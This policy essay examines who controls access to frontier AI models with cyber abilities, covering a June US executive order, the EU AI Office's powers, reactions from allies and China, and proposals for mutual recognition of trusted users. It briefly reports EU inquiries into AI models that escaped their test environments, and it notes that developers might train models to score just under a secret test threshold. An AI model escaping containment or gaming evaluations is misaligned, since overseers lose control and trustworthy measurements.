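### The US executive order of 2 June

President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and then decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

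The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and work with the government to choose those partners. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* says that earlier drafts reportedly set the period at 90 days and that the order contains no criteria for choosing partners.

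The order tells officials to help American agencies and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It doesn't exclude foreign partners, but a hospital in Denmark can't tell from the order whether it could ever qualify. The order creates no enforceable rights, so a refused applicant would have to rely on some other law in court, as the customer that sued over the June controls did.

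The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. Ten days later, Lutnick imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under export law. The two are legally compatible because the limit applies only to that section and the order leaves agencies' other powers intact.

Hurel uses "capture" to mean that a government can easily shape what developers offer. Each developer negotiates with the government alone, and a company that officials have just labelled a supply-chain risk is in a weak position to refuse. Developers also have commercial reasons to agree, since trusted status can help them win government contracts. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, warned that officials could use their role in choosing partners to disadvantage companies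 in conflict with the administration. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request fits this account, although OpenAI may have shared the government's concerns.

The administration finalised the framework in August, according to WCBI's *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. More than a month later, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

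A reasonable argument for keeping the threshold secret is that developers who knew the exact test could train a model to score just below the line. But this doesn't justify keeping the criteria for partners secret.

### The request about Britain's testing institute

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) until US authorities had reviewed them. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems first and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. AISI's director had just told a parliamentary committee that the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, which is consistent with the official's statement if US agencies tested it first.

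Mint also quotes Anthropic as saying that it withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI because the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". So the unofficial claim that the model was limited to American organisations in September was apparently right.

By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Within a few weeks, a close ally's testers had faced a new restriction and then learned that it was gone, apparently without a published rule either time. AISI wanted the models for safety testing, while a company might want them to defend its own network. But if an allied government can't find out whether it will have access, a foreign company probably has even less chance of finding out.

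### The EU's powers under published law

The European Union's AI Act publicly sets out what its regulator can demand. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to provide documents and information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn of possible fines.

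If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to do this. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and must give reasons. A developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

The act, as passed in 2024, also has a public threshold. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, but the developer can argue that its model doesn't. The threshold is a cruder measure than a good test of cyber abilities, since a small model can be dangerous and a large one fairly harmless. But a developer can work out in advance whether it applies.

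The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that in early November the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about models that had escaped their test environments, and that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen admitted the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. The Commission says it has only requested information so far.

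People still disagree about what the published law means. The act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so some experts think it doesn't cover these incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A Commission official answered that it can apply if an escaped model affects the EU market. Both sides can read the exemption and argue about it, which outsiders can't do with the NSA's threshold.

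Articles 91 and 92 also don't determine which users get a model. They let a regulator inspect a model, but they don't entitle a Danish hospital, for example, to use Mythos 5. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that even ENISA, the EU's own cybersecurity agency, got the model only after Brussels negotiated for it.

| | Developers | US government under the June order | EU AI Office |
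|---|---|---|---|
| What it decides | Which users get a model or ability | Which models are covered, and, with developers, who gets early access | Whether developers obey the AI Act |
| Published criteria | Yes, in varying detail | No | Yes |
| What someone who objects can do | Apply again, or ask the company to reconsider | Nothing under the order itself | A developer can challenge a fine in court |
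| What it offers a foreign defender | A chance to apply to some programmes | No stated route | No right to use a model |

### What allies did after the shutdown

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in France within days of the June order. French President Emmanuel Macron met separately with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Hurel, the leaders' meeting with AI companies didn't address the order and produced nothing conclusive.

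Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call" (Rieger, 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*). Gomez has a commercial interest, since Cohere sells an alternative to American models. But Anthropic had given the Canadian government access to Mythos earlier that month, and a government that lost a security tool overnight would have reason to agree with him.

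After the controls ended, a European Commission spokesman said the EU wanted to intensify its talks with Anthropic and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. An assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates asked that trusted partners help shape such controls and apply similar standards, so that nobody had to accept rules "imposed" on them. Both statements appear in Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a repost of an Axios report.

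European governments still cooperated with Washington. In late June, while the controls were in place, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure supplies of AI hardware and critical minerals. A Cohere executive described governments' approach as using American technology where they could and building alternatives where they couldn't.

Hurel also points to European plans for home-grown AI as a sign that American restrictions encourage them. The order can't have caused all of these plans, because some were under way before it.

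| Measure | When it began | Did the June order prompt it? |
|---|---|---|
| The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, meant to expand European computing infrastructure | The Commission announced the plan in April 2025 | No |
| Latam-GPT, a Latin American model | Chile's president presented it in February 2026 | No |
| A "fully sovereign" British frontier model from a group including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK | The group announced it around the time of the order | Probably not, since such a partnership takes time to arrange |
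| The letter from technology and security executives asking Lutnick to lift the controls | June 2026, after the order | Yes |

The order probably had more effect on how people argued for these projects than on whether they existed. From June on, supporters of a European model could cite an actual American cutoff instead of a hypothetical one.

### Whether exclusive access serves the United States

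In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, Mark Jamison (2026) argues for selling American AI as widely as possible, though he accepts restrictions on hostile governments and on abilities with clear military uses. If Washington refuses ordinary foreign customers, he expects them to buy from other suppliers and stay with them. American developers would then lose revenue and feedback that help them improve their models, and the United States would lose influence over technical standards.

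Just Security makes a related argument that American success depends on whether allied governments adopt American technology standards and whether the best engineers still want to build companies in the United States. The administration partly agrees. Its American AI Export Program offers financing and aims to integrate foreign AI companies with American technology, according to the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*. But a foreign ministry that accepts the offer has to worry that the Commerce Department might later cut off access to the model it depends on.

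Jamison's argument fits a public model such as Fable 5 better than it fits Mythos 5. A few hundred vetted security teams can't create much of the dependence that millions of customers can create by making a product the standard. He also overstates the competition when he writes that a Chinese model released in June might match Mythos in cybersecurity. He probably means GLM-5.2, which the US government's testers judged similar to the older Claude Opus 4.6.

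The case for exclusive access is that American defenders can fix their systems first, and a short head start could be valuable when a model writes exploits. Trump has said that the United States is "leading everybody by a lot", and every additional foreign account also gives thieves and distillers another way to copy the technology behind that lead.

However, the United States can keep a lead over China without withholding the model from Denmark. Withholding it also delays fixes to foreign-maintained software that Americans rely on. If Chinese open-weight models are four months behind, a 30-day government review uses up a quarter of that time before any other partner can start work, and a longer wait for foreigners uses up more. A brief priority period for the most critical American systems is therefore easier to defend than restricting the model to Americans indefinitely.

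### China's talks about restricting its own models

Foreign users who lose American models may not always be able to turn to Chinese ones. In the weeks before 8 July, officials from China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). They had not settled the scope or timing.

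Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access* adds that the talks covered unreleased models and that officials discussed including open-weight ones. They also considered making the theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law and limiting who could invest in AI start-ups. Chinese officials worried that Mythos could find flaws in software China depends on.

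The June order may have strengthened the case in Beijing for such limits, but China had begun tightening control earlier. In April its planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. In May the government increased its scrutiny of overseas deals involving Chinese technology and data.

It isn't clear whether the July talks led to any rule. Z.ai took part and still published GLM-5.3's weights about two months later, so any limit adopted by then did not stop that release. If Beijing restricts future models, countries without their own models will depend on two governments that both treat access as a favour. They would keep the open-weight models they had already downloaded, but those would fall further behind newer ones each month.

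### Shared standards and mutual recognition

In September the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "single set of global principles and standards" on AI. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A single set of global rules therefore seems unlikely soon.

Hurel proposes that developers and governments first agree on what they must disclose, on a shared vocabulary for levels of access, and on published criteria for trusted status, with formal standards to follow. She suggests doing this through existing bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and the international network of AI safety and security institutes. The shared vocabulary matters because the term "trusted partner" doesn't specify whether the partner may analyse malware or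 attack a power grid.

Governments could also keep their own systems and accept each other's checks. Customs agencies already do something like this. The United States and the EU have recognised each other's "trusted trader" programmes since 2012. When European officials have checked a company's supply-chain security, American customs officers treat its shipments as lower risk, but they can still open a container.

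For AI, a Danish authority could check the careful foreign security firm against a published standard. An American provider would accept the result without repeating the whole process, but would still monitor how the firm uses its models and suspend the account if necessary. The firm could then show the same approval to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Such a system would need protection against weak assessors, because an attacker would apply wherever the checks were easiest. Participating governments would have to inspect each other's work and be able to stop recognising approvals from a country whose checks were poor. They would also need to tell providers within hours of withdrawing a firm's approval. Countries with no qualified assessor could use a regional one, preferably with financial help for small applicants.

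A firm's country would still matter under mutual recognition. A Chinese assessor might examine a firm's security competently, but the firm would still have to obey Chinese intelligence officers. Participants would probably refuse to recognise some governments' approvals, or recognise them only for less dangerous abilities. They should publish and explain those limits, so that a Danish firm doesn't lose access because of a concern about China.

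Refused applicants would need someone outside the provider to hear their appeal. If the refusal rested on classified evidence, a cleared reviewer could examine it and tell the applicant as much as was safe. The reviewer would have to work quickly, because winning the appeal would matter little once open-weight models caught up. In the meantime, the provider could let the applicant use the model for lower-risk work such as malware analysis.

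Developers could start without governments by accepting some of each other's checks, but the Commerce Department could still override them with another is-informed letter. Foreign firms would have much more reason to rely on the system if the US government promised to give approved users notice and reasons before cutting them off, except in an emergency, and to review any emergency cutoff within days.
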